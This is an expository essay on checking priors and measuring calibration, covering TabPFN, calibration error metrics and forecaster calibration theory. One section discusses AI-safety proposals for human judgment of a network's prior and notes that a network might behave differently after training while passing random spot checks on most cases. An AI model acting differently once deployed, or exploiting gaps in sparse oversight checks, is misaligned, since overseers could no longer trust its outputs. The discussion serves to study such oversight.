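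The result can also depend on why the clinic stopped collecting data. Suppose it has a uniform prior and sees 99 healthy patients followed by an ill one. The tail probability is 100% if the clinic had planned to test 100 patients, but Evans and Moshonov's formula gives 1% if it had planned to continue until the first ill patient. The posterior is the same in both cases. They explain that a uniform prior makes little sense under the second plan because it gives weight to prevalences near zero, where the search might never end. For continuous data, the tail probability can also depend on which of several equivalent summaries one picks. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) avoids this problem by measuring how far the data move the posterior from the prior.

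Statisticians still use the 2006 test, and *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) applies it to a problem in particle physics. But *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) concedes that no method of checking a prior against data is definitive. It recommends that an analyst who finds a conflict move through a sequence of weaker priors, chosen without using the data, until the conflict is gone. This repairs the analysis of the current data, but the weaker prior is still untested for the next clinic.

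### Checks that assume the prior is right

Some procedures with similar names check only the computation. In simulation-based calibration, which Talts and colleagues described in 2018, the tester draws a prevalence from the prior, simulates patients, has the software compute a posterior, and records where the true prevalence falls in it. If the software works, the true value lands in each tenth of the posterior 10% of the time over many repetitions. This is a good way to find programming errors and poor approximations, but it can't reveal a bad prior, because the simulated truths come from that prior. Correct software would pass with either Beta(10,90) or a prior centred on 50%.

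*Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated* (Cockayne, Graham and colleagues, 2021) generalizes the idea to any method that turns a starting distribution and data into a new distribution. Exact Bayesian inference passes the paper's test, but so does a method that ignores the data and returns the prior unchanged. If a method passes, its intervals contain the truth as often as they should, averaged over truths drawn from the prior. At the screening clinic, where the true rate of illness is 1%, the 90% interval computed from the hospital's prior and 100 patients always misses that rate, because it lies entirely above 1% even when none of the patients is ill.

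### TabPFN and its invented worlds

The designers of a prior-fitted network choose its prior by writing a program that generates datasets. The best-known example is TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2023. A user gives it a table of labelled cases and a new case, and it returns a probability for each label in one pass, without training on the user's data.

TabPFN's training data come from structural causal models. A program draws a random graph of variables, makes each variable a random function of its causes, and picks one variable as the label. It then generates a table from this model, hides some of the labels, and trains the network to predict them. The developers choose the details of this process. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original TabPFN drew half of its datasets from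 causal models and half from random neural networks, while its competitor TabICL used 70% neural and 30% tree-based causal models. These proportions don't come from a survey of real tables.

Anyone who has the generating program could run a prior predictive check by simulating thousands of tables and seeing whether their own looks unusual among them. But a random causal model has no obvious summary statistic like the number of ill patients, so the tester would have to choose which features of the tables to compare and would miss a mismatch in any other feature.

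Even if the generator is well chosen, the network may not use the prior it defines. McCarter (2025), in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, gave TabPFN tiny datasets and plotted its predictions. With one red point at −1 and one green point at +1, the probability of green wiggled slightly between the points instead of rising smoothly, and the boundary between the colours was off-centre. Averaging over several runs with shuffled columns and labels mostly removed these oddities. When McCarter duplicated the red point, however, the probability of green *increased* on the green side. TabPFN also failed to pick up repeating patterns, and its predictions moved closer to 50% as it saw more cycles. It isn't clear whether such behaviour is correct under the generator's prior or a flaw in the network. Checking this against the published generator would require calculating the exact Bayesian answer,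 which the network was designed to avoid.

TabPFN nevertheless did well on real data unlike its training data. One task was to classify 57 bladder samples, each with 22,283 gene measurements, although TabPFN was designed for at most 100 columns. It almost matched logistic regression and clearly beat two other standard methods. All the methods did worse when the test samples came from a separate laboratory batch, but their ranking changed little. On images, TabPFN was competitive when the training set was small but fell behind when it was larger. These results are evidence against the suspicion that TabPFN had merely been tuned to public benchmarks. However, they apply to only one set of weights, and when McCarter repeated the small experiments on version 2, the predictions were less smooth.

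### When the real task lies outside the prior

If the prior includes the real task and the posterior concentrates on it, an ideal PFN's predictions approach the right probabilities as the user supplies more labelled cases. If the task lies outside the prior, this isn't guaranteed. Thomas Nagler's *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) divides the error into two parts. Random error disappears with more data because the transformer architecture ensures that no single case has much influence on the prediction. Systematic error disappears only if the network relies increasingly on cases similar to the new one, which the architecture doesn't ensure. In *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation*, Pickens, Gohel and Satya (2026) conclude from Nagler's work that users have to test such networks on each kind of task.

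Kobialka and colleagues found another way for a PFN to go wrong. For example, a prior might contain only two kinds of place, equally common. In hospitals, 10% of patients are ill and 80% are old. In clinics, 1% are ill and 20% are old. Age makes no difference to a patient's risk within either place. Without labelled cases, a network trained on this prior gives an old patient an 8.2% chance of illness and a young one 2.8%, because an old patient is probably in a hospital. Kobialka and colleagues call such a prior non-separable, meaning that the distribution of inputs carries information about the rule that produces the labels. They show that simple causal models already have this property. If the real place is one of the two kinds, the effect of age on the predictions fades as labelled cases reveal which kind it is.

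The prior contains no place like a screening clinic for pensioners, where 80% of patients are old and 1% are ill. At such a clinic, each patient's age multiplies the odds in favour of "hospital" by a typical factor of 2.3, and each diagnosis multiplies them by only 0.93. After 20 labelled patients, the odds are typically above a million to one. The network then predicts a 10% chance of illness for everyone, and more data increase its confidence in this wrong answer. If the prior had treated age and prevalence as independent, the prediction would have settled at 1%. Kobialka and colleagues prove that the loss from this effect can be arbitrarily large. For these networks, it is therefore unsafe to assume that enough data will correct a poor prior.

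### Building change into the prior

One response is to include change in the invented worlds. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) adds a second causal model that gradually alters the first, so the network learns to extrapolate trends. On 18 synthetic and real datasets with changes over time, it reached an average accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternative. This helps if the real change resembles the simulated ones and already shows in the labelled data. The method would suit a hospital where prevalence has been falling for years, but not a sale to a screening clinic, because the hospital's records contain no sign of that change.

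Another response is to let users supply the prior. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer that receives several example datasets before the one of interest. The examples show what tasks of this kind tend to look like. A screening clinic, for instance, could supply records from other screening clinics without retraining the model. In simulations with 20 example datasets of 50 cases each, the predictions closely matched an exact Bayesian calculation given the same data and the correct family of priors. When the examples changed, the predictions shifted as they should under a different prior. The model did not simply add the example cases to the new ones.

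Their test on real temperature records shows the risk. When the training data covered a whole year, two example datasets from the same region improved the predictions, including those for the following year. The researchers then trained on the first half of 2019, holding back its last two weeks for validation, and tested on the second half. The examples reduced the average log loss on the validation weeks from −1.28 to −2.06 (lower is better, and it can be negative for continuous quantities), but increased it on the second half of the year from −0.39 to 7.13. Anyone who relied on the validation results would have included the examples and got far worse predictions. For a variant that ignores the order of the example datasets, the examples increased the loss on the second half much less, from −0.58 to −0.20, but the validation results again favored including them.

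### Having people judge the prior

Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, proposed in *Learning the prior* (2020) that people should judge the assumptions directly. A network trained on old cases and used on new ones has to extend what it learned somehow, and how it does so depends on accidents of its design and training. Christiano wants human judgment to do this part. His procedure needs old cases with outcomes and new cases without them:

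1. Take a text Z of a few pages, which sets out background facts, rules of thumb and estimates.
2. Ask people how plausible Z is before they see the data. Call their answer Prior(Z).
3. Ask people to predict individual cases, old and new, on the assumption that Z is true. Train a network f to imitate these predictions.
4. Search for the Z that maximizes log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), where the sum runs over the old cases x and their outcomes y.
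5. Use f with this Z to predict all the new cases.

Suppose the hospital scanned most of its sickest patients on a new machine. A network trained directly on the records might learn to associate the machine with illness. Under Christiano's scheme, a text that treats the machine as a sign of illness might fit the records better than a text about shadows by 2 units of log probability. If people consider the machine text 1,000 times less plausible, it loses 6.9 units, and the text about shadows scores higher overall. With ten times as many records, the better fit would be worth 20 units and the machine text would score higher, unless people found a text that explained the connection. Beth Barnes argues for the scheme in *Imitative Generalisation* (2021) using photographs of dogs. If all the huskies in the training set stand on snow, a network may learn to recognize snow, while a person would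 prefer a description of the dog.

The claimed benefit is that nobody has to trust the network outside its training distribution, because it learns from a random sample of the new cases and only has to handle more of the same kind. Evan Hubinger, another AI-safety researcher, replied in *Learning the prior and generalization* (2020) that drawing both sets of cases from the same source doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a network might still behave differently after training. He thinks the scheme is valuable because people can check the network during use by picking cases at random, working out their own answers from Z, and comparing them with the network's. Such checks limit the average rate of disagreement but are weaker on rare cases. If 200 random checks find no disagreement, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% (with 95% confidence). Only 1% of the screening clinic's patients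 are ill, so that rate would leave room for the network to be wrong about all of them.

Christiano himself raised two further problems. Searching for a good Z may be much harder than training a network normally. And people who have read a few pages may predict worse than a network that has learned from millions of cases, so Z would have to be far longer than anyone could read. He hoped AI systems could help people judge such a text piece by piece, but this depended on unproven methods.

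The scheme also checks the network against people's judgments rather than outcomes. Two texts might describe the shadow in the same way but give the screening clinic different prevalences, 1% and 10%. The hospital's records fit both equally well, so the choice depends entirely on which prevalence people find more plausible. For a patient with the shadow, the network learns to answer 8.3% with the first text and 50% with the second. In both cases it agrees with the human judges and passes every spot check, so only diagnoses from the clinic, or another outside source on its prevalence, could show that a text's prevalence is wrong.

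## Measuring calibration from labelled data

Suppose the screening clinic now has confirmed diagnoses for a large random sample of its own patients, and knows what probability the hospital's model gave each of them. The data come from the right place, so the clinic only has to find out how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a stated probability and the true frequency at that stated probability:

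ECE(f) = E | P(Y = 1 | f(X)) − f(X) |

Here X is the scan, f(X) is the model's probability of illness, and Y is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. At the clinic, the model gives 108 of every 1,000 patients a 50% probability of illness, when the correct probability is 8.3%. It gives the other 892 a probability of 1.2%, when the correct probability is 0.1%. The gaps are 41.7 and 1.1 percentage points. Averaged over all 1,000 patients, the gap is 5.5 points.

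Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, want such a measure to be actionable, meaning that a low value guarantees something about decisions, and testable, meaning that a finite sample is enough to estimate it. ECE is actionable. Suppose people act whenever the probability exceeds a threshold τ, and the loss is τ for acting needlessly and 1 − τ for wrongly doing nothing. Someone who trusts the model then loses, on average, at most ECE more per case than someone who makes the best possible use of its outputs. In the earlier example with a threshold of 20%, the average loss per patient from the model's decisions was 0.013 higher than necessary on this scale, well below the limit of 0.055.

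For this model, ECE is also easy to estimate, because there are only two outputs and the clinic can count the ill patients at each. A sample of about 1,100 patients would give the frequency of illness among those with the sign to within 5 percentage points. But a neural network usually gives almost every patient a slightly different probability, which leaves too few patients at each output to estimate a frequency by counting.

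### When no score occurs twice

If each score (the probability the model outputs) occurs only once in the sample, the observed frequency at that score is either 0% or 100%. Using these frequencies directly would give an ECE of 33 points even for a perfectly calibrated model with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a larger sample would not correct this error.

No cleverer method can fully solve this. Suppose a model's scores all lie near 50% and never repeat. In one world, each patient has a 50% chance of being ill, so the model is calibrated. In another, the tenth decimal of the score determines the diagnosis: patients with an even digit are ill and those with an odd digit are healthy. The true frequency at each exact score is then 0% or 100%, and the ECE is 50 points. A few thousand diagnoses would look the same in both worlds. (A tester who suspected the tenth decimal could check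 it, but there are endless other rules of this kind.)

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state a general version for the squared ECE, which averages the squared gaps. If a model's possible scores include an interval around some value c, then for any estimator and any sample size there are distributions on which the average estimate is wrong by c(1 − c)/2, or arbitrarily close to that. At c = 0.5 this is 0.125, halfway between the two worlds' squared ECEs of 0 and 0.25.

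Rossellini and colleagues prove a related theorem about procedures that use n labelled cases to produce a model f_n. Suppose a procedure guarantees that

P( ECE(f_n) ≤ c ) ≥ 1 − δ

for every possible distribution of the data. Then, for every distribution,

P( S_γ ≤ n² ) ≥ 1 − 2e(c + δ + 1/n) / σ_γ²

S_γ is the smallest number of distinct values that covers all but a share γ of the model's scores. σ_γ², which measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, is the smallest value of E[Var(Y | X) · 1(X ∈ A)] over all sets of inputs A that contain at least a share γ of the population. A procedure with a strict guarantee on ECE must usually return a model whose scores mostly fall on a limited number of values.

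A population where every outcome is a fair coin flip shows how strict this is. There, σ_γ² is 0.25γ. A procedure that always returns continuous scores has infinitely many values, so the left-hand side is zero for any γ below 1. This is possible only if c + δ + 1/n is at least 0.25/(2e), or 0.046. Such a procedure therefore can't guarantee an ECE below 3 points with 99% confidence, however many labels it receives. Platt scaling, a popular correction that fits an S-shaped curve from the model's probabilities to the outcomes, is normally such a procedure.

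The clinic could avoid the theorem by rounding the scores to whole percentages, which leaves 101 values and makes counting possible again. The result would then apply only to the rounded scores.

### Grouping similar scores

Most testers estimate ECE by binning. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often 15, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of positive outcomes there. The estimate depends on the number of bins. In a wide bin, scores that are too low can offset scores that are too high. For example, a bin might hold two equally large groups of patients, one with a score of 45% of whom 55% are ill, and one with a score of 55% of whom 45% are ill. The average score and the share of ill patients are then both 50%, so the estimate misses the miscalibration in both groups. A narrow bin may hold so few outcomes that the share of positive ones differs from the average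 score by chance, and the estimate counts this difference as miscalibration.

Chatterjee and Barber calculate the second error for a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread scores. With K equal bins and n cases, the squared binned estimate averages about K/(6n) when the bins are well filled, although the true value is zero. With 250 cases and 15 bins, this is 0.01, equivalent to a typical gap of 10 percentage points. With 100 bins, some are empty, and the exact formula gives 0.061, slightly less than K/(6n) but still equivalent to a typical gap of 25 percentage points.

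*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) removes this bias. A patient's error is the outcome minus the score. The squared average error in a bin contains the square of each patient's error and the products of different patients' errors. If the model is calibrated, the products average zero but the squares are still positive, so T-Cal subtracts the squares. It does this for several bin widths and reports miscalibration if the result at any width is larger than a calibrated model would plausibly produce. The tester chooses the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that the test reports miscalibration when the model is calibrated.

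The test works only if patients with similar scores have similar gaps. Lee and colleagues prove that no test can reliably detect miscalibration if the gap r(z) at score z is merely a continuous function, since a continuous function can still change direction as often as one likes. They assume that it is Hölder smooth, which for an exponent s between 0 and 1 means

| r(z₁) − r(z₂) | ≤ L · | z₁ − z₂ |^s

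For larger s, a similar condition applies to the derivatives of r. With s = 1 and L = 1, two patients whose scores differ by one point have gaps that differ by at most one point. The world of the tenth decimal violates this badly. It looks the same as the calibrated world in any sample, so the clinic can't confirm smoothness from its data.

Lee and colleagues say that passing T-Cal means only that there is no statistically significant evidence of miscalibration. If the smoothness is known and there is enough data to detect an ECE of a given size, a pass is also evidence that the ECE is below that size, but the tester has to supply both the smoothness and the data.

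Chatterjee and Barber's own measure, rankECE, does without bins. They sort the n cases by score, write Z for a case's score, and multiply each case's error by the next one's:

rankECE estimate = (1/n) Σ (Y_i − Z_i)(Y_{i+1} − Z_{i+1})

Two neighbours have almost the same score but independent outcomes, so if the gap between the score and the actual outcome rate is 41.7 percentage points, the product of their errors (outcome minus score) averages 0.417². Averaging these products over neighbouring pairs approximates the squared ECE.

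Suppose the true frequency alternates between 20 points above the score and 20 points below it, with 25 full cycles over the range of scores. The squared ECE is 0.04. With ten bins, the binned version is at most 0.016 however large the sample, while rankECE with 10,000 cases is at least 0.037. If the frequency alternated fast enough, though, cases with neighbouring scores would often have gaps of opposite sign, and rankECE would also be close to zero. In general, rankECE is never above the squared ECE and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total variation of r, the sum of all its rises and falls. Without a limit on V, rankECE can therefore show that a model is miscalibrated but not that it is calibrated.

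Chatterjee and Barber also tried the method on four language models that judge whether Amazon reviews are positive. The true ECE of these models is unknown, so the reference value was itself a binned estimate from 50,000 reviews, with the bias removed. The method came closer to this value than binning did. Ten bins worked well for two of the models and poorly for the other two, and a tester wouldn't have known in advance which.

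### Replacing ECE with something easier to estimate

Other researchers change the measure so that it needs no smoothness. Błasiok and colleagues proposed distance from calibration in 2023. It is the distance from the model to the nearest perfectly calibrated one:

dCE(f) = inf E | g(X) − f(X) |, over all perfectly calibrated g

Its estimation error shrinks like 1/√n for any distribution. But Rossellini and colleagues show that it is not actionable, using an example that works well with weather. It rains on 75% of days, and a forecaster says "75%" every day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Now the forecaster says "74.9%" on the days when it will rain and "75.1%" on the days when it won't. Each forecast has moved by only 0.1 points, so the distance from calibration is at most 0.001. The ECE, however, jumps from zero to

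0.75 × 0.251 + 0.25 × 0.751 = 0.376

With a change of ε instead of 0.001, it is 3/8 + ε, so it stays above 3/8 however small the change.

Whether the jump is reasonable depends on how people use the forecasts. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is at least 75% now takes it only on dry days. If carrying a needless umbrella is a loss of 0.75 and getting wet is a loss of 0.25, their average daily loss is 0.375, twice as much as with the constant forecast, even though the distance is only 0.001. They would have lost nothing if they had taken the umbrella only on rainy days.

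Rossellini and colleagues propose a compromise, the Cutoff Calibration Error:

Cutoff(f) = sup | E[ (Y − f(X)) · 1(f(X) ∈ I) ] |, over all intervals I

Cutoff adds up the signed errors within each range of scores and takes the total from the worst range. For the altered rain forecasts, the worst range contains only "74.9%", and the result is 0.75 × 0.251 = 0.188. For the hospital's model at the clinic, all the gaps have the same sign, so the worst range is the whole scale and the result equals the ECE, 0.055. Cutoff is always at least dCE²/9 and at most ECE. It is far below ECE when gaps alternate quickly between positive and negative, because they then cancel in any range wide enough to hold many of the predictions.

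In exchange, the guarantee for decisions is weaker. A user who acts when the score passes a threshold loses at most twice the Cutoff error compared with the best *monotone* reinterpretation of the scores, one that moves in a single direction as the score rises. Rossellini and colleagues consider this standard sensible because nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. In their simulations of a misspecified model, avoidable losses tended to be small when ECE and Cutoff error were low, but had little connection with distance from calibration.

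Cutoff error also leads to a certificate that holds for every distribution:

1. Train a model on half of the labelled cases.
2. Estimate its Cutoff error on the other half.
3. Keep the model if the estimate is below the target c by a safety margin of (20 + √(2 log(1/δ)))/√(n/2).
4. Otherwise, replace it with a constant forecast, the average outcome in the second half.

The final forecast has a Cutoff error of at most c with probability at least 1 − 2δ, except for very small c. This assumes only that the cases are independent draws from the deployment environment, which excludes forecasters who adapt to past outcomes. But the margin is so large that certifying a Cutoff error below 10 points with 90% confidence takes more than 50,000 cases in the second half, even if the measured error is zero. With fewer cases, the clinic would get the constant forecast of about 1%, which is calibrated but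 doesn't help it choose whom to test.

A clinic that wants to repair the model rather than replace it can use isotonic regression, which fits the outcomes with a non-decreasing function of the score. The recalibrated model's Cutoff error also shrinks like 1/√n for any distribution. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve instead, so it can leave the model miscalibrated even with unlimited data if the true frequencies don't follow such a curve.

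### Asking users to round

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, object to restricting users to monotone reinterpretations. They suggest that this restriction lets users correct only a general upward or downward bias, not over- or underconfidence. That seems too harsh, because if a model predicts 10% and 90% where 20% and 80% are right, the correction is monotone and Cutoff error detects the overconfidence. Their objection applies when the gaps between predicted and correct probabilities alternate in sign.

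Bairaktari and colleagues start from swap regret, the amount a user would have gained by replacing one action with another every time they took it. The umbrella user's swap regret is 0.375. The calibration decision loss, introduced by Hu and Wu in 2024, is the largest swap regret over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can both limit this regret for users who act on the exact score and approach zero as the sample from a calibrated model grows. They therefore have users first round the score at random, up or down to a multiple of 1/m, with probabilities that leave its average unchanged.

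For a given m, let π_j be the share of cases rounded to j/m and q_j the frequency of the outcome among them. The soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL) is then

SCDL_m = max over i of [ Σ_{j≤i} π_j (q_j − (i+1)/m)₊ + Σ_{j>i} π_j (i/m − q_j)₊ ]

SCDL = min over m = 2, 4, 8, … of max( SCDL_m, 1/m )

where (x)₊ is x if positive and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers cases whose rounded score is below a threshold although their true frequency is above it, and the second covers the reverse. The last line balances the error that remains after rounding against the coarseness of the rounding.

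If SCDL is at most α, users who round to a suitable grid have a swap regret of at most 4α. For the altered rain forecasts, SCDL is about 0.024, and the grid has steps of 1/64. After rounding, the umbrella user reads both forecasts as 75% about 94% of the time and loses about 0.20 per day, close to the loss with the constant forecast. Rounding removes most of the harm, but it also discards information that could have told the user exactly when it would rain. Because of the factor of 4, an SCDL of 0.05 still allows a swap regret of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

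The estimation error of SCDL shrinks like log(n)/√n for a calibrated model and slightly more slowly in general, compared with n^(−1/3) for binned ECE. SCDL's rate is close to the best possible, but because of the logarithm, and ignoring unknown constants, log(n)/√n falls below n^(−1/3) only at about 24 million cases. SCDL may well have the smaller constant, since Bairaktari and colleagues report that its estimates varied less than those of the other measures in most of their experiments.

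### How many labels it takes

The table below compares what these results imply for samples of 14,042 and 250 questions. The first is the size of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and the second is typical for one of its subjects. All figures are in percentage points.

| What the tester wants to know | 250 labels | 14,042 labels | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, size of the unavoidable error (Wang) | 8.4 | 2.2 | Smooth gaps, 15% of answers wrong, constants omitted |
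| Whether the ECE is zero, smallest detectable value | 11.0 | 2.2 | Smooth gaps, constants omitted |
| Cutoff error, 95% margin | no guarantee | 19 | Independent cases |
| Square root of rankECE, 95% limit if the estimate is zero | 44 | 16 | Independent cases |

The second row uses a rate that Ingster proved in 1986 for telling two smooth distributions apart. Lee and colleagues reduce calibration testing to this type of problem. The smallest detectable difference shrinks like n^(−2s/(4s+1)), which is n^(−2/5) for s = 1, so halving it takes 5.7 times as many labels.

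The last two rows hold for every distribution and use cautious constants, so they overstate the usual error. For a calibrated model with scores near 50%, the estimated Cutoff error would typically be about 0.7 points with 14,042 labels and 5 points with 250. The clinic can expect similar accuracy in practice, but it can certify only the larger figures in those two rows.

The first row comes from *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by a single independent author. Wang argues that no method can estimate ECE with an error below the order of (Lε/n)^(1/3). Here ε is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and L limits how fast the gap changes with the score. For L = 1 and ε = 0.15, the formula gives 0.022 and 0.084, matching the preprint. For L of about 1.4 and ε of about 0.16, Wang reports 0.028 on the full exam, but the formula gives 0.025.

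The formula comes from balancing the two errors of binning. With B bins, cancellation within bins adds an error of at most about L/B, and chance adds about √(εB/n). On the full exam the two are equal at about 45 bins, where each is 0.022. Together they allow an error of 0.044, so "2.2 points" is an order-of-magnitude estimate, not a precise floor. The proof that no method can do better also assumes that scores are concentrated near the model's accuracy, and the bound it establishes is smaller than the formula by a logarithmic factor.

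The exponent of 1/3 fits earlier peer-reviewed work by Futami and Fujisawa (2024), who recommended making the number of bins proportional to n^(1/3), which leads to the same rate. The exponent is also consistent with the faster rate for detection, because a tester can detect miscalibration without measuring its size accurately. Wang describes the role of ε as new, and so far only this preprint supports it.

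The formula implies that as a model's errors become rarer, the floor falls in absolute terms but rises relative to the error rate. Wang's conclusion that better models are harder to audit therefore holds only in the relative sense. On 14,042 questions, the floor is 15% of the error rate when the model gets 15% of its answers wrong, and 89% when it gets 1% wrong. At the 1% error rate, a tester could hardly distinguish a calibrated model from one whose confidence is off by as much as its error rate. Wang suggests choosing which cases to label according to their scores, which would reduce the estimation error to the order of √(ε/n), or 0.3 percentage points at the 15% error rate.

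Wang also compares the floor with typical improvements on 11 benchmarks and finds that the improvements on 7 of them are too small to verify. This comparison is less convincing, because researchers usually report accuracy on several of these benchmarks, such as programming tests. Accuracy on MMLU has a floor of only 0.6 points by Wang's own figures.

### Subgroups and missing knowledge

Even if the clinic had enough labels to show that its model's ECE is practically zero, patients with the same score could still belong to groups with different risks, as in the earlier cancer example. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires calibration within every subgroup that a computation can pick out, not only in the population as a whole.

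A tester can check calibration well in a few large subgroups, but not in every subgroup that might matter. Each check uses only that subgroup's labels. A group that makes up 5% of 14,042 cases has about 700 labels, and Wang's formula then gives a floor of 6.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the full set. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, with an average of 14 labels each. If the tester used a false-alarm rate of 5% for each combination, about 51 would seem miscalibrated even if none were.

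Multicalibration also can't show whether the model lacks information that no listed subgroup captures. In an example from *Experts Don't Cheat*, a model might predict a 50% chance of heads because it has identified a coin as fair, or because it can't tell coins biased towards heads from coins biased towards tails. It is calibrated in both cases. The paper's solution is to collect two independent outcomes for each input and train the model to predict the second given the first.

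If the coin is fair and the model knows it, the first flip is no help and the prediction stays at 50%. Now suppose half of the coins land on heads 90% of the time and half 10% of the time, and the model can't tell them apart. Two heads in a row have a probability of 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 41%. After one head, the model should therefore raise its prediction to 0.41/0.5 = 82%. The paper turns this change into an estimate of the model's ignorance:

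V = P(heads) × ( P(heads | first flip was heads) − P(heads) ) = 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16

This equals 0.4², the average squared distance between the model's 50% and the coins' true probabilities. The paper proves that the two are equal whenever the model's predictions of *pairs* are calibrated. If V were 0.0001, at least 95% of such coins would have a true probability within 4.5 percentage points of 50%.

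In one experiment, models predicted how people label small, ambiguous pictures, each labelled by more than 50 people. The best model trained on pairs estimated a squared distance of 0.054, and the actual distance was 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks, whose disagreement is a common measure of ignorance, estimated 0.014 when the actual distance was 0.053. On a harder version of the task, the ensemble's actual distance rose to 0.148, but its estimate stayed at 0.014 and its ordinary calibration error stayed at 0.03. The model trained on pairs estimated 0.153, and the actual distance was 0.150.

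A tester can also use pairs to check a model that is not calibrated. For an input with score p and outcomes Y₁ and Y₂, the product (Y₁ − p)(Y₂ − p) equals, on average, the squared distance between p and the input's true probability. rankECE uses a similar product, but its two outcomes come from different patients with similar scores, so differences in risk between those patients average out. With real pairs, those differences still count, and the tester needs no smoothness assumption. If the products from 10,000 pairs average zero, a standard bound limits the typical distance to about 12 percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the true probabilities are.

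The pairs are hard to get. To train a model to predict how often patients with a given scan are ill, the clinic would need two patients with the same scan. It could instead ask two radiologists to judge each scan, but the model would then learn how radiologists judge scans.

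## What passing a calibration test proves about a forecaster

The guarantees for labelled samples assume that cases are independent draws from one unchanging environment. Patient cases rarely meet this assumption, because infections spread and referral habits change. A line of research that began with weather forecasting drops it. Each day a forecaster gives a probability of rain, then sees whether it rains before giving the next one. The weather may change at any time and may even depend on the forecasts. Calibration here means that, in the long run, the forecast probabilities match how often it rains.

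### Why the forecaster's own prior can't be the judge

The statistician Philip Dawid studied Bayesian forecasters in this setting in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Such a forecaster has a prior over all possible sequences of weather and updates it every day. A tester picks days to check, using any rule that relies only on what is known before that day's weather, such as "all days with a forecast near 30%" or "all days after a rainy day". Among the days picked up to day k, let p_k be the share with rain and π_k the average forecast. Dawid proved that, if the tester never stops picking days,

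p_k − π_k → 0 with probability one

where the probability is the forecaster's own. Every Bayesian is therefore certain of being calibrated, including two Bayesians whose priors contradict each other.

The hospital's diagnostic model shows that this certainty doesn't guarantee good forecasts. The model gives each patient with the sign a 50% chance of illness, regardless of earlier patients' outcomes. Suppose that 9 of the first 108 such patients at the screening clinic are ill. Under the model, the probability of so few is about 10⁻²⁰. The model still gives patient 109 a 50% chance, because its prior allows no explanation except chance. A model with a more flexible prior would adapt to a low prevalence, but it would also assign probability 1 to its forecasts being calibrated in the long run.

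Dawid points out that a Bayesian can't consistently correct the next "50%" forecast on the grounds that such events have happened only 8.3% of the time so far. The forecast already takes those outcomes into account, so the correction would assign a second probability to the same event on the same information. He finds this troubling for the theory, since no realistic forecaster is so sure of their own calibration. Dawid's result also depends on the forecaster learning the earlier outcomes. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, note that a Bayesian who doesn't learn them expects to be calibrated only under further conditions.

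The certainty is justified if the prior allows for the true process and the data eventually identify it, because the forecasts then approach the true probabilities. But calibration is a weak check on whether this has happened. Suppose each day is either rainy or dry, with an 80% chance of matching the day before. A forecaster who believes that days are independent, and starts with a uniform prior on the chance of rain, will settle near 50%. These forecasts are calibrated, since it rains on half of all days. A tester can expose the mistake by checking only the days after rain, 80% of which are rainy, but has to think of that check first.

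### An opponent who controls the weather

Dawid left open whether some prior might be calibrated on every possible sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, answered that none is. For any forecaster, he described random weather in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. Dawid replied with a simpler construction without randomness, in which an opponent looks at each forecast, makes it rain if the forecast is below 50%, and keeps it dry otherwise.

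Take the forecaster with the uniform prior, whose forecast is (rainy days so far + 1)/(days so far + 2):

| Day | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 50% | dry |
| 2 | 1/3 = 33% | rain |
| 3 | 2/4 = 50% | dry |
| 4 | 2/5 = 40% | rain |
| 5 | 3/6 = 50% | dry |
| 6 | 3/7 = 43% | rain |

The pattern continues forever, with no rain when the forecast is 50% and rain whenever it is lower. The same method works against any deterministic forecaster, meaning one whose forecast is fixed by the information received so far. It rains on every day with a forecast below 50% and on no other day. At least one of these two groups contains infinitely many days, and in that group the average forecast stays at least 50 percentage points from the actual frequency of rain.

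In this example, though, the forecasts approach 50%, and it rains on half of all days. From day 10 onwards, a tester who groups all forecasts between 45% and 55% would see almost perfect calibration. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, make this point about their own forecasting method, whose forecasts also approach 50% against such an opponent. Nobody who reads the forecasts with limited precision can detect the failure, but it can still harm anyone who decides by a sharp threshold of 50%, like the umbrella user.

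### How common are the sequences that cause failure?

The construction yields one bad sequence for each forecaster, which might be a rare exception. Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecaster has uncountably many. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot goes further. He uses a very weak standard that requires calibration only on two groups of days, those with forecasts of at least 50% and those with lower forecasts. He proves that the sequences on which a given forecaster meets even this standard are "meagre", which means negligibly few in a topological sense.

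The proof uses the Banach–Mazur game. Two players build an infinite sequence of weather by taking turns adding as many days as they like. Player 1 wins if the forecaster is calibrated on the finished sequence, and Player 2 wins otherwise. John Oxtoby proved that the set of sequences on which Player 1 wins is meagre exactly when Player 2 can force a win.

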